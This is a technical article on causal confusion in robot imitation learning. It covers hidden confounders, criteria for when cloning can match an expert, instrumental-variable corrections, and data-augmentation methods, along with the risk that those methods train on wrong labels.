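The number of bits measures how much of the demonstrator's behaviour a policy fails to reproduce, not how often it fails at the task. The expert in the earlier example grips the cup by the handle when the window is bright and by the rim when it is dark. If both conditions are equally common, a policy that ignores the window loses a full bit, more than in the bottle example, but it picks up the cup just as often.

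To see why, fix the instruction and let r(u, a) be the chance of success, which depends on the relevant variables and the action but not on V. The demonstrator's success rate is

Σ p(u, v) π(a | u, v) r(u, a) = Σ p(u) p(a | u) r(u, a),

where p(a | u) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in situation u, averaged over V. The right-hand side is also the success rate of a policy that ignores V and reproduces those average frequencies. So ignoring V is harmless if V affects success only through the demonstrator's choice of action. The same argument works for a task with many steps, provided that V doesn't affect how U changes from one step to the next. It fails for the bottle because the chance of a collision depends on where the bottle is.

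The policy has to reproduce the frequencies of the demonstrators' actions. A policy trained to minimize squared error could aim halfway between the handle and the rim and miss both.

| Demonstrator's reaction | If the robot copies it | If the robot ignores its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steers around a bottle | Avoids the bottle | Often passes too close or hits it |
| Waits for the machine's green lamp | Loads the part at the right time | Sometimes loads too early |
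| Changes grip with the light | Succeeds as often | Succeeds as often |
| Slows down when dazzled by the sun | Slows down in sunlight for no good reason | Slows down at random in any light |

The last row shows that ignoring V does not remove a bad habit. If the demonstrator moved slowly in the 30% of recordings made in sunlight, a policy that can't detect sunlight will move slowly 30% of the time in any light. Removing the habit requires changing the demonstrations, for example by drawing the curtains before recording.

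Psychologists have measured how people react to things that can't get in their way, and most of the reactions are small, such as a change in grip of about a millimetre. A robot can copy or ignore these reactions with little effect on its success, unless the task leaves almost no room for error.

### When the demonstrator knows more than the robot

Now suppose the demonstrator ignores V but uses something the robot can't observe, such as a memory or a view from another angle. Call it W. The recorded actions then follow

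p(a | u, v, l) = Σ_w π(a | u, w, l) p(w | u, v, l).

The demonstrator's rule π doesn't include v, but if v is evidence about w, v changes the second factor and so helps predict an action it didn't influence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations generally contain unobserved confounders when the learner can't see everything the expert saw.

The water jug mentioned earlier is an example. Suppose the cup is full half the time, and the demonstrator can see whether it is full but the robot can't. The demonstrator lifts full cups slowly and empty ones quickly. The jug is on the table in 90% of recordings with a full cup and 10% of those with an empty one. A cloned policy that uses the jug lifts 18% of full cups too fast, compared with 50% for one that ignores it. If people start putting the jug away after filling the cup, the policy that uses the jug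 lifts 90% of full cups too fast.

### When imitation is still possible

Missing information doesn't always prevent a robot from matching the demonstrator's results. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact criterion for a single decision. It requires a causal diagram that includes the outcome Y, meaning how well the task goes, even though the recordings don't contain Y. The test has three steps:

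1. Choose a set Z of variables that the learner can observe before acting.
2. Erase every arrow that leads out of the action in the diagram.
3. Check whether the action and Y are independent given Z in the remaining diagram.

If a set Z satisfies the π-backdoor criterion, a policy that copies the demonstrator's action frequencies given Z achieves the same distribution of outcomes as the demonstrator. If no set satisfies it, no policy learned from the recordings is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's outcomes in every situation that fits the diagram.

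Erasing the arrows removes the action's effect on the outcome. Any remaining connection comes from something that influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome. For example, how full the cup is affects both how the demonstrator lifts it and whether water spills. If tiredness affects only the speed the demonstrator chooses, it leaves no such connection, so the robot can ignore both the tiredness and the dark window that accompanies it.

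Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with drone footage of a motorway. Drivers respond to the tail light of the car ahead, which the drone can't see. In a simplified version, the right action depends on whether the tail light matches a second variable that the drone records. The driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. In the recordings, each action occurs half the time whatever the second variable is, so the clone acts at random and earns 0.5 on average. If the tail light influenced the driver's action but had no other effect on the reward, the clone would earn as much as the driver without seeing the light.

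Extra information can make a clone worse, even when conditions don't change after the recordings. In another version, the recordings also show a car on the left, whose braking depends on the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the outcome, but the tail light doesn't affect it directly. The left-hand car's braking helps predict the driver's action because both respond to the tail light. The driver's actions don't depend on the weather, but a clone that uses the braking acts differently in different weather. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim compared each clone's outcome probabilities with the driver's. The total difference was 0.0018 without the left-hand car and 0.2937 with it.

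The criterion is strict because it has to hold for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram. In one example that fails it, a policy that always takes the same action still matches the demonstrator's 82% success rate. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give an algorithm that uses the actual probabilities to find some of the cases where imitation is possible even though the criterion fails.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a case in which the clone needs to use something the demonstrator never looked at. A driver looks ahead and reacts to car horns from behind and from the side. The recordings have no sound, but they show all the surrounding cars, whose positions determine when a horn sounds. A clone can therefore match the driver by watching the cars ahead, behind and to the side. A test that compared the clone's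 inputs with the driver's gaze would wrongly count the clone's use of the cars behind and to the side as a spurious dependence. Without the side camera, no policy in this example scores more than 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

They also extend the criterion to tasks with several actions. Their test works backwards from the last action, replacing each later action with the learner's version before checking the earlier one. An early action passes if it meets the ordinary criterion or if the later actions stop it from affecting the outcome. Suppose a robot has to turn a tray to face the right way, but at first only the demonstrator can see which way that is, so the robot has to guess. If a label then comes into view and the robot's second action follows it, a wrong guess does no harm. If the second action relies on the tray's current direction, as the demonstrator could safely do, the mistake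 remains.

Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four causal diagrams to compare ways of choosing a policy's inputs. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the expert's results and the clone's.

| Situation | Inputs chosen by the criterion | Only visible inputs the expert used | All visible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra input misleads the clone | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
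| The clone needs an input the expert didn't use | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The second action has to correct the first | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| No choice of inputs guarantees a match | – | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The gaps are small because the models were random, whereas the motorway examples were designed to show large failures. But a clone that uses everything it can see can do either better or worse than one that uses only what the expert used.

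The effects can be much larger in longer tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a four-legged robot walking through a maze in the wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass, whose reading depended on both the robot's direction and the wind. In a medium-sized maze, the expert reached the goal 87.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for a cloned policy that didn't use the compass and 0% for one that did. In a large maze, the figures were 55.9%, 39.8% and 0%. With a simulated humanoid and a vibration sensor in place of the compass, using the sensor reduced the cloned policy's success rate in the medium maze only from 10.4% to 5.4%.

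The wind during these tests differed from the wind in the demonstrations, which made the compass misleading. For the three other learning methods that Tagor and colleagues tracked during training, policies with and without the compass did about equally well while the wind stayed the same, so tests in the original conditions would not have revealed the fault. The remedy also requires someone to know the causal diagram, which is difficult when the input is a camera image and the hidden influence is a person's memory.

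### Past states as instruments

A hidden influence can also distort how a policy responds to relevant variables. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot flying a small drone in a persistent wind. The recordings show the drone's actual movements, which are the sum of the pilot's intended movements and the wind's effect. A windsock in view would help predict these movements even if the pilot never looked at it. The drone's position is misleading too, because the wind that pushed the drone off course may still be blowing.

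Suppose the pilot tries to fly along a line and at each step moves halfway back towards it. Let s_t be the drone's distance to the right of the line, a_t its recorded sideways movement, and u_t a fresh gust that lasts for two steps:

a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_{t−1},  s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t.

If the gusts are independent and equally strong on average, behaviour cloning with squared error finds a slope of −0.25 instead of −0.5. When the drone is to the right, a rightward gust has often pushed it there and is still pushing, so the recorded corrections look too weak. More recordings would give the same wrong slope.

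One can correct this error with an instrument, a variable that affects the input, is independent of the hidden influence, and affects the output only through the input. The drone's position one step earlier qualifies, because it precedes the gust that affects both the current position and the current movement. In this example, if the earlier position is 1 m further right, the current position is on average 0.75 m further right and the current movement 0.375 m further left. Dividing −0.375 by 0.75 gives −0.5, the coefficient in the pilot's true rule.

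Swamy and colleagues developed two methods that do this for neural networks. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone, then uses it in a simulator to generate new current states from past ones. The gusts that affected the recorded actions did not affect these new states, so a second round of cloning can recover the expert's rule. ResiduIL, which needs no simulator, trains one network to predict the policy's errors from the past state, and trains the policy to leave no error that this network can predict. Both methods did better than behaviour cloning in three simulated control tasks.

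Comparing the ordinary clone with the corrected policy can also reveal the problem. With enough data, the difference between them equals the average hidden influence in each state. In the drone example, the difference is 0.25 s_t, so the distortion is greatest far from the line.

If the hidden influence lasts longer, the learner has to use an earlier state as the instrument, and earlier states are weaker predictors of the current one. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) consider influences such as a driver's fatigue or distraction, which may last for many steps. They propose a statistical test to find a past state early enough to use. The test fails if all the relationships are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, because every candidate then passes.

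In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska point out that a demonstrator may know about some hidden influences but not others. In their example, airline staff set profit margins with seasonal demand in mind, while fluctuating costs that the staff don't know about also affect the recorded prices. The learner should reproduce the response to the season but not the effect of the costs. Their method uses older history as the instrument and infers the season from it. In their simulation, behaviour cloning did little better than acting at random, even with access to the history. ResiduIL removed much of the effect of the costs but had no information about the season. The new method came closest to the expert.

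The new method's advantage nearly disappeared when the cost fluctuations lasted 20 steps. Seasonal demand changed about every 30 steps, so history old enough to serve as an instrument revealed little about the current season. Shao and colleagues also assume that the unknown influence simply adds to the action and has a known maximum duration. A gust of wind may meet these conditions, but a demonstrator's memory of checking the left drawer does not, because it determines which drawer to open and can last the whole task.

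### Demonstrators who see less

Researchers can restrict what the demonstrator knows instead of correcting for it. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the scene from demonstrators but kept it in the recorded images. They tested this in two video games and with a real robot arm.

In one game, 20 volunteers steered a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, sometimes seeing the whole maze and sometimes only the area around the mouse. With the restricted view, they took 51.6 steps on average instead of 28.6, because they had to explore. A policy trained on 2,000 restricted-view demonstrations and one trained on 2,000 full-view demonstrations did about equally well in the training mazes. In new mazes, the restricted-view policy scored 6.37 and the full-view policy 3.35. To check whether the longer demonstrations explained the difference,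 Zisselman and colleagues trained a third policy on 4,608 full-view demonstrations, which contained slightly more steps in total than the restricted-view ones. It scored only 3.65.

The robot had to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes. Demonstrators controlled the arm while watching images from cameras on its wrist. In the restricted condition, software masked the hole, so they had to find the right angle by trial and error. In a further experiment, they saw the hole through random noise. The table shows success rates for robots trained on two shapes, the square and the star, with 24 attempts per shape.

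| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new shape) | Ellipse (new shape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Mild noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Moderate noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |

The improvement on new shapes is far too large to be chance. Hiding more is not always better, since under heavy noise the demonstrators themselves failed in over 40% of attempts.

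Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a cloned policy falls short on new tasks. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of training tasks and I is the information the demonstrator has about which task it is solving. Cutting I to a quarter shrinks this term as much as quadrupling m. The proof assumes a finite set of possible actions, so it covers the games but not the robot's continuous movements.

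These experiments hid relevant information from the demonstrators, so they aren't evidence that ignoring nuisance variables helps. An ideal expert would look at the hole before inserting the peg. The results show that the most efficient demonstration isn't always the best one to learn from. A demonstrator who can see a star-shaped hole turns the peg straight to the right angle, which a clone can copy only if it recognises the shape. When the demonstrator can't see the hole, they search for the angle in a way that also works for other shapes.

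The restricted demonstrations probably also helped in another way. They contained more near misses and corrections, which help a robot learn to recover from its own mistakes. This would explain why the robot also did better on the square and the star. Zisselman and colleagues equalised the number of steps only for the maze, so the peg results don't separate the two explanations. They also gave the peg demonstrations themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, whereas volunteers provided the maze data.

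The restricted demonstrators relied heavily on memory, which is a hidden influence on their actions for any policy that receives only the current image. Suppose a demonstrator who can't see the hole always turns the peg clockwise first, then turns it back if that fails. If the right angle lies clockwise, the peg passes the 20° mark once, moving clockwise. If it lies anticlockwise, the peg passes the mark twice, once in each direction. The hole's angle therefore helps predict which way the peg is turning at 20°, although the demonstrator couldn't see the hole. For a policy with a record of the directions already tried, the hole adds no information. Zisselman and colleagues gave their policies a memory for this kind of behaviour and describe that memory as crucial.

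The same technique could be applied to real nuisances. If software masked the wall in the demonstrator's view, the demonstrator couldn't react to it, and the task would be no harder. Showing demonstrators only what the robot's cameras record would also remove one source of hidden influences. Zisselman and colleagues didn't test such a mask, and they placed each board in a black bin to keep the background out of the images. A mask would only control what the demonstrator does, so if the recorded images still showed the wall and its colour happened to predict the cup's position, the clone could still learn to rely on the colour.

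## Training methods that impose the assumption

To stop a learner from relying on irrelevant observations, such as the wall, researchers change the training data, the policy's inputs or the way the policy represents those inputs. Most of these methods need someone to decide beforehand which parts of the scene are irrelevant, and any mistake in that decision directly affects the policy.

### New backgrounds, old actions

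If the expert would act the same way in front of any wall, an engineer can change the wall in a recording and keep the recorded action as the label. Making altered copies like this is called data augmentation. In RoboAug, Wang and colleagues use the boxes that a person has drawn to cut the robot and the relevant objects out of every frame. An image generator makes a new tabletop scene, and software pastes the cut-out pixels onto it:

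new image = M × original image + (1 − M) × generated background,

where M is 1 at relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. They turned 50 demonstrations of each task into 300 this way.

Augmentation can help even when the robot sees less than the expert. In the earlier example, the window blind matched the cup's side in 90% of recordings, and a robot that judged the cup's side correctly 80% of the time did best by following the blind. If an engineer adds five copies of each recording with the blind in a random position, the blind matches the cup's side in only (0.9 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or about 57%, of the data, so the robot does best by following its own view of the cup.

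Wang and colleagues tested their policies with new backgrounds, lighting and unfamiliar tabletop objects all at once. The table gives average success rates over five tasks for each robot. GenAug is an earlier augmentation method.

| Robot | No augmentation | GenAug | RoboAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-5e, one arm | 9% | 31% | 47% |
| AgileX, two arms | 16% | 34% | 60% |
| Tian Gong 2.0, humanoid | 19% | 42% | 67% |

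These are large gains, though the best policies still failed in at least a third of trials. The copies show new scenery but no new movements, and Wang and colleagues point out that 300 related recordings are less useful than 300 independent ones. When they varied the number of copies on one task, about five per original worked best, and performance fell rapidly with more than 15.

The method fails when M leaves out something the demonstrator responded to. If nobody drew a box around a bottle that the demonstrator avoided, the copies show the detour without the bottle. Wang and colleagues describe a similar fault in earlier methods, where the policy learned to grasp empty space because software failed to detect the target object.

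### Recombining objects

An engineer can also move objects that the expert is not currently using. In *RoCoDA*, Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024) split each demonstration into phases wherever the gripper opens or closes. For each phase, they list which objects depend on one another. They then create a new scene by taking the state of each independent group of objects from a different demonstration in the same phase, and render the scene in a simulator.

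For example, while a robot stacks one block on another, a third block may be waiting elsewhere on the table. Ten demonstrations give ten positions for the third block and ten arrangements of everything else, which can be paired to make 100 scenes. Each scene is labeled with the action recorded for its arrangement of everything else, wherever the third block is placed.

Ameperosa and colleagues measured what recombination adds to the other kinds of augmentation in RoCoDA. In stacking three blocks, it raised the success rate from 58.7% to 69.3%. The gain was only about two percentage points in an assembly task and in a task with a coffee machine, where fewer parts can vary independently. Recombination also helps less when there is plenty of data. In a separate comparison on block stacking, it raised the success rate from 10% to 30% with 200 demonstrations, but only from 63% to 70% with 1,000.

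Recombination creates combinations of U and V that nobody recorded. If the blind always matched the cup in the demonstrations, swapping in the blind from another demonstration would create the missing scenes, and keeping the original action would label them as if the expert had used the cup. If the expert had used the blind instead, every label in those scenes would be wrong. The new scenes therefore encode the engineer's assumption that the expert ignored the blind, and they add no evidence about what the expert used.

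The division into phases raises a related problem, because an object the gripper has not touched may look independent of the current movement even when it is in the arm's path.

### Choosing which changes to train on

Many altered scenes teach a policy nothing, because it already handles them. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, look for the changes that disturb a particular policy. They show it a recorded moment twice, once unaltered and once with a change that should not affect the expert's action. For a short run of T steps, they calculate the action drift,

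d = (1/T) Σ ‖a′_t − a_t‖,

where a_t and a′_t are the policy's actions in the original and altered scenes, rescaled so that no joint or direction dominates.

Drift can be measured without trial runs, and it predicted failure well. Across 22 kinds of altered scene, its rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.88 in a task where two simulated arms pass a cube between them and 0.95 in a task where one arm stacks cubes.

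The scenes with the highest drift may all cause the same mistake, so D'urso and colleagues select a small set that covers many different reactions, with more weight on the large ones. They then fine-tune the policy on that set, using the demonstrator's original actions as labels. The table shows average success rates in altered scenes after training on 20 selected examples for cube transfer and 30 for cube stacking.

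| Examples added | Cube transfer | Cube stacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Random | 56% | 60% |
| Highest drift | 74% | 63% |
| Varied reactions, favouring high drift | 96% | 76% |
| Many more random examples | 100% | 89% |

Careful selection greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but a large random set performed even better. These results are averages over three training runs, and D'urso and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The advantage was also less consistent in scenes altered in ways that the candidates did not include.

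D'urso and colleagues must start with changes that do not alter the correct action, because drift measures only how sensitive the policy is, not whether it should be sensitive. They note that shadows and surface textures sometimes help a robot judge an object's position, and that someone must filter the candidate changes so that the old labels still make sense.

### Asking people what matters

Instead of varying the irrelevant parts of the image, a designer can remove them. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask the demonstrator which parts to keep. The demonstrator sticks small printed markers on important objects, or names them aloud while working. Training then has two stages:

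1. Software finds the marked and named objects and blacks out the rest of each image. A policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal representation must reproduce the markers' positions.
2. A second network receives the full images and learns to produce the representation that the first network computed from the masked ones.

The robot then works from ordinary images, without markers or masks.

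An expert can name relevant objects that the robot arm never touches. In one simulated task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a sliding door if it was off. The expert names the bulb, which plays the same role as the machine's green lamp in the earlier example. The policy learned the task from 40 demonstrations and did better than the methods it was compared with.

Ten students also taught a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about eleven ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained policies on seven minutes of each kind of data. The policy trained with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for ordinary behaviour cloning. Each method had only 27 trials, and eight of the ten students had interacted with robots before.

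The markers also give the learner the exact positions of objects, so blacking out the background does not account for all of this improvement. In a simulated picking task, Dai and colleagues' policy almost always lifted a block from the middle of the table, where it had never been in the demonstrations, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But the policy's image network had trained on additional scenes that showed the block in random positions and supplied its location.

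Dai and colleagues also argue that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features, including irrelevant ones, but their own linear model implies roughly linear growth. With N examples and d independent features of equal variance, the error in each estimated weight does not depend on d, and estimating the weights adds about σ²d/N to the average squared prediction error, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the demonstrated actions. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many examples to keep this error the same, which is still a good reason to remove useless features.

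The method needs a complete account from the demonstrator, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. If someone steers around a bottle without mentioning it, the software blacks it out, and the policy loses information the demonstrator used. The second stage worsens the problem by training the network to turn full images, bottle included, into a representation computed without the bottle. Even a careful demonstrator could leave something out, since a person's hand can avoid obstacles they are unaware of, as happened with the patient with extinction.

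### Learning which inputs to drop

Other methods try to find the relevant inputs from the demonstrations themselves. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, assume that the expert's action depends only on some elements of the input, without knowing which. A footnote excludes clutter that gets in the way of a grasp. They multiply the list of input features s by a learned matrix M,

z = Ms,

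and give the policy only z. The weights in each row of M must add up to one, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. M and the policy train together on the usual squared error, in the hope that weight will move to the features that predict the action best.

This works when a nuisance is a noisy copy of something relevant, because using the copy adds error, but it fails when the robot sees the relevant variable less precisely than the nuisance. Suppose the camera locates the cup with a typical error of 2 cm, and a bowl always stands beside the cup at a distance that varies by about 1 cm. If the two errors are independent and the robot can locate the bowl precisely, the best estimate of the cup's position weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. This puts 80% of the weight on the bowl and 20% on the cup, even though the expert reached for the cup every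 time.

The input features must also be separable, so that each can be dropped without the others. Parekh and colleagues provide the outline of every object as separate numbers, but they also include features from an ordinary image network, which mix objects and background. They suspect that this mixing is why their method lost almost half of its success rate in simulation when the table and lighting changed. It still usually did better than the alternatives, but the paper reports the advantage as at least 30% in one place and about 9% in another, perhaps because one figure is relative and the other is in percentage points.

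M is the same in every scene, so it must either keep or suppress the bottle's position in all of them, whether or not the bottle is in the way. But if the demonstrator often steers around bottles, suppressing their positions increases the training error, so the learner tends to keep them. TransMASK is therefore less likely than a hand-drawn mask to remove a real influence, but more likely to preserve a demonstrator's bad habit.

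*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Causal-ACT, which applies de Haan and colleagues' search over subsets of variables to the image features of a modern robot policy. In simulation, the demonstrations showed six spare cubes on the table, and the test scenes had none. An ordinary policy did drastically worse without the cubes, and Causal-ACT substantially outperformed it.

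The Causal-ACT paper argues that the features need not separate different aspects of the scene, although de Haan and colleagues had assumed that they do. It proves that the rule from features to action is well defined even if the features influence one another, which is true because an action cannot change the image that prompted it. But the proof does not show that anyone can tell from recordings which features the expert used. It also does not help when a single feature combines the cup's position with the wall's colour, because the learner can only keep or drop that feature as a whole.

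### Representations that stay stable

A learner can also look for a representation in which the same rule predicts the expert's action in every setting, as in invariant causal imitation learning, which Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar proposed in 2021. This method requires demonstrations from several settings, each labelled with its setting. If the blind matches the cup's side 90% of the time in one laboratory and 60% in another, only a rule based on the cup stays the same in both. The learner can therefore reject the blind without anyone identifying it as a nuisance.

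If the blind matches the cup 90% of the time in both laboratories, this evidence disappears. A habit that the demonstrators share in every setting will also look stable. A real influence can look unstable. For example, if bottles stand in the arm's path in one laboratory and to the side in the other, their effect on the action will differ unless the representation also captures the arm's path.

Compressing the representation is a poor substitute for several settings. A common method, the information bottleneck, penalises all the information that a representation z keeps about the input s. Parekh and colleagues split that information into two parts:

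I(s; z) = I(U; z) + I(V; z | U).

Only the second part concerns nuisances, so the penalty on the first part also discourages the learner from keeping the cup's position. The representation may keep the wall's colour if the penalty is too weak, or lose the cup's position if it is too strong.

RoboAug approaches stability differently, by training the image network to represent the same relevant object similarly in different images and different objects differently. On two tasks, this step alone raised the success rate from 15% to 33%, and adding it to the new backgrounds raised the rate from 55% to 68%. When Wang and colleagues kept this step but removed the part of the network that weights regions of the image, success fell to 15%, compared with 55% for the new backgrounds alone.

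DILL, a method from September 2026, also aims to learn representations that are stable across settings. It scored 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. RoboAug scored 93.3%, but only on ten LIBERO-Plus tasks and three kinds of change, and a policy with no augmentation already scored 79.8% on that subset. The DILL and RoboAug scores are therefore probably not comparable.

### Collecting varied demonstrations

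All of these methods save the demonstrator work by assuming what the demonstrator would do in a changed scene. The alternative is to change the scene and record the demonstrator doing the task again. The recordings then show whether the demonstrator responds to a change such as a new wall.

Demonstrating a task under every combination of factors can require too many scenes. Five factors, such as wall colour and lighting, with four values each make 4⁵, or 1,024, scenes. Changing one factor at a time from a standard scene takes only 1 + 5 × 3, or 16. In 2024, Jensen Gao, Annie Xie and colleagues studied whether robot policies trained on factors separately can handle them in combination, which would let a demonstrator skip most of the 1,024 scenes. They often could, although on a real robot this depended heavily on also training with an existing robot dataset.

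The cloning loss does not guarantee this result. With two factors, data that vary one factor at a time fill one row and one column of the table of combinations, which satisfies Peters' condition but leaves the other cells empty. A policy's behavior in those empty cells depends on the network and on what it has already learned, as with the missing scene in the earlier example.

Varying only one kind of nuisance is risky. When D'urso and colleagues added examples of a single kind, such as distractors, the policy improved on that kind and sometimes on related ones, but its success rate was still zero in at least one other altered scene. They suggest first measuring drift, then recording new demonstrations in the scenes that disturb the policy most. This would combine the efficiency of selection with labels from the demonstrator, but they have not yet tried it on a real robot.

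### A bottle with the wrong label

The main danger of augmentation is that an engineer who misjudges what is irrelevant will train the policy on wrong actions. In the earlier example of the red cup and the bottle, the gripper has to move more than 4 cm aside to clear the bottle. Suppose that in 50 real recordings the bottle is always on the same side, and the demonstrator swings the gripper out 15 cm on the clear side. In another 50, the table is bare and the demonstrator goes straight to the cup. An engineer who regards bottles as distractors makes five copies of each bare-table recording, pastes in a bottle where it stood in the first 50, and keeps the straight reach as the label.

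The training data now contain 300 reaches with a bottle in the way, and 250 of them go straight through it. A policy trained with the log loss goes straight in five cases out of six. A policy trained with squared error predicts the average detour, which is 2.5 cm (15 cm × 50/300), and hits the bottle every time. Without the copies, either policy could have learned the full 15 cm detour.

Neither RoboAug's pasting formula nor RoCoDA's recombination compares the old action with the new scene. RoCoDA discards failed attempts when it moves an object and transforms the arm's movement to match, but Ameperosa and colleagues describe no such check for recombined scenes. Even that check might miss an action that no longer suits the scene, because an arm can knock over a bottle and still pick up the cup.

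Selecting scenes by action drift can make the problem worse. A policy that has learned to avoid bottles will change its action sharply when one appears, so D'urso and colleagues' procedure would give the scene a high drift score and favour it for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would then teach the policy to stop avoiding the bottle. If the policy had never learned to avoid bottles, the drift would be close to zero and the procedure would not favour the scene. The filtering that D'urso and colleagues call for therefore has to come before the selection.

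The other methods assume the labels are correct. TransMASK would train on 250 examples in which the bottle makes no difference, so it would be less likely to keep the bottle. A method that selects stable rules might treat the real recordings and the copies as two settings and reject the bottle as unstable because it changes the action in only one of them. In CIVIL, naming the bottle would keep it in the image but would not correct the action. A low nuisance mass ratio would not reveal the fault either, because a policy that ignores the bottle scores better if the bottle counts as a nuisance.

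| Possible check | Would it reveal the wrong label? |
|---|---|
| Loss on held-out altered copies | No, because they contain the same error |
| Loss on held-out real recordings | Yes, if some of them have a bottle in the way |
| Action drift | Only if the policy already avoids bottles and a person inspects the scenes with high drift |
| Replaying the action in a simulator | Yes, if any collision counts as a failure |
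| Trial runs, as in de Haan and colleagues' method | Yes, if the trials include such bottles and collisions lower the score |
| Asking the demonstrator to act in the altered scene | Yes |

The engineer can do the last check on a random sample of the altered copies instead of all of them. If 5% of the copies have an object in the way, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the engineer found one, they would know that the rule for making copies is wrong and could correct it before training.
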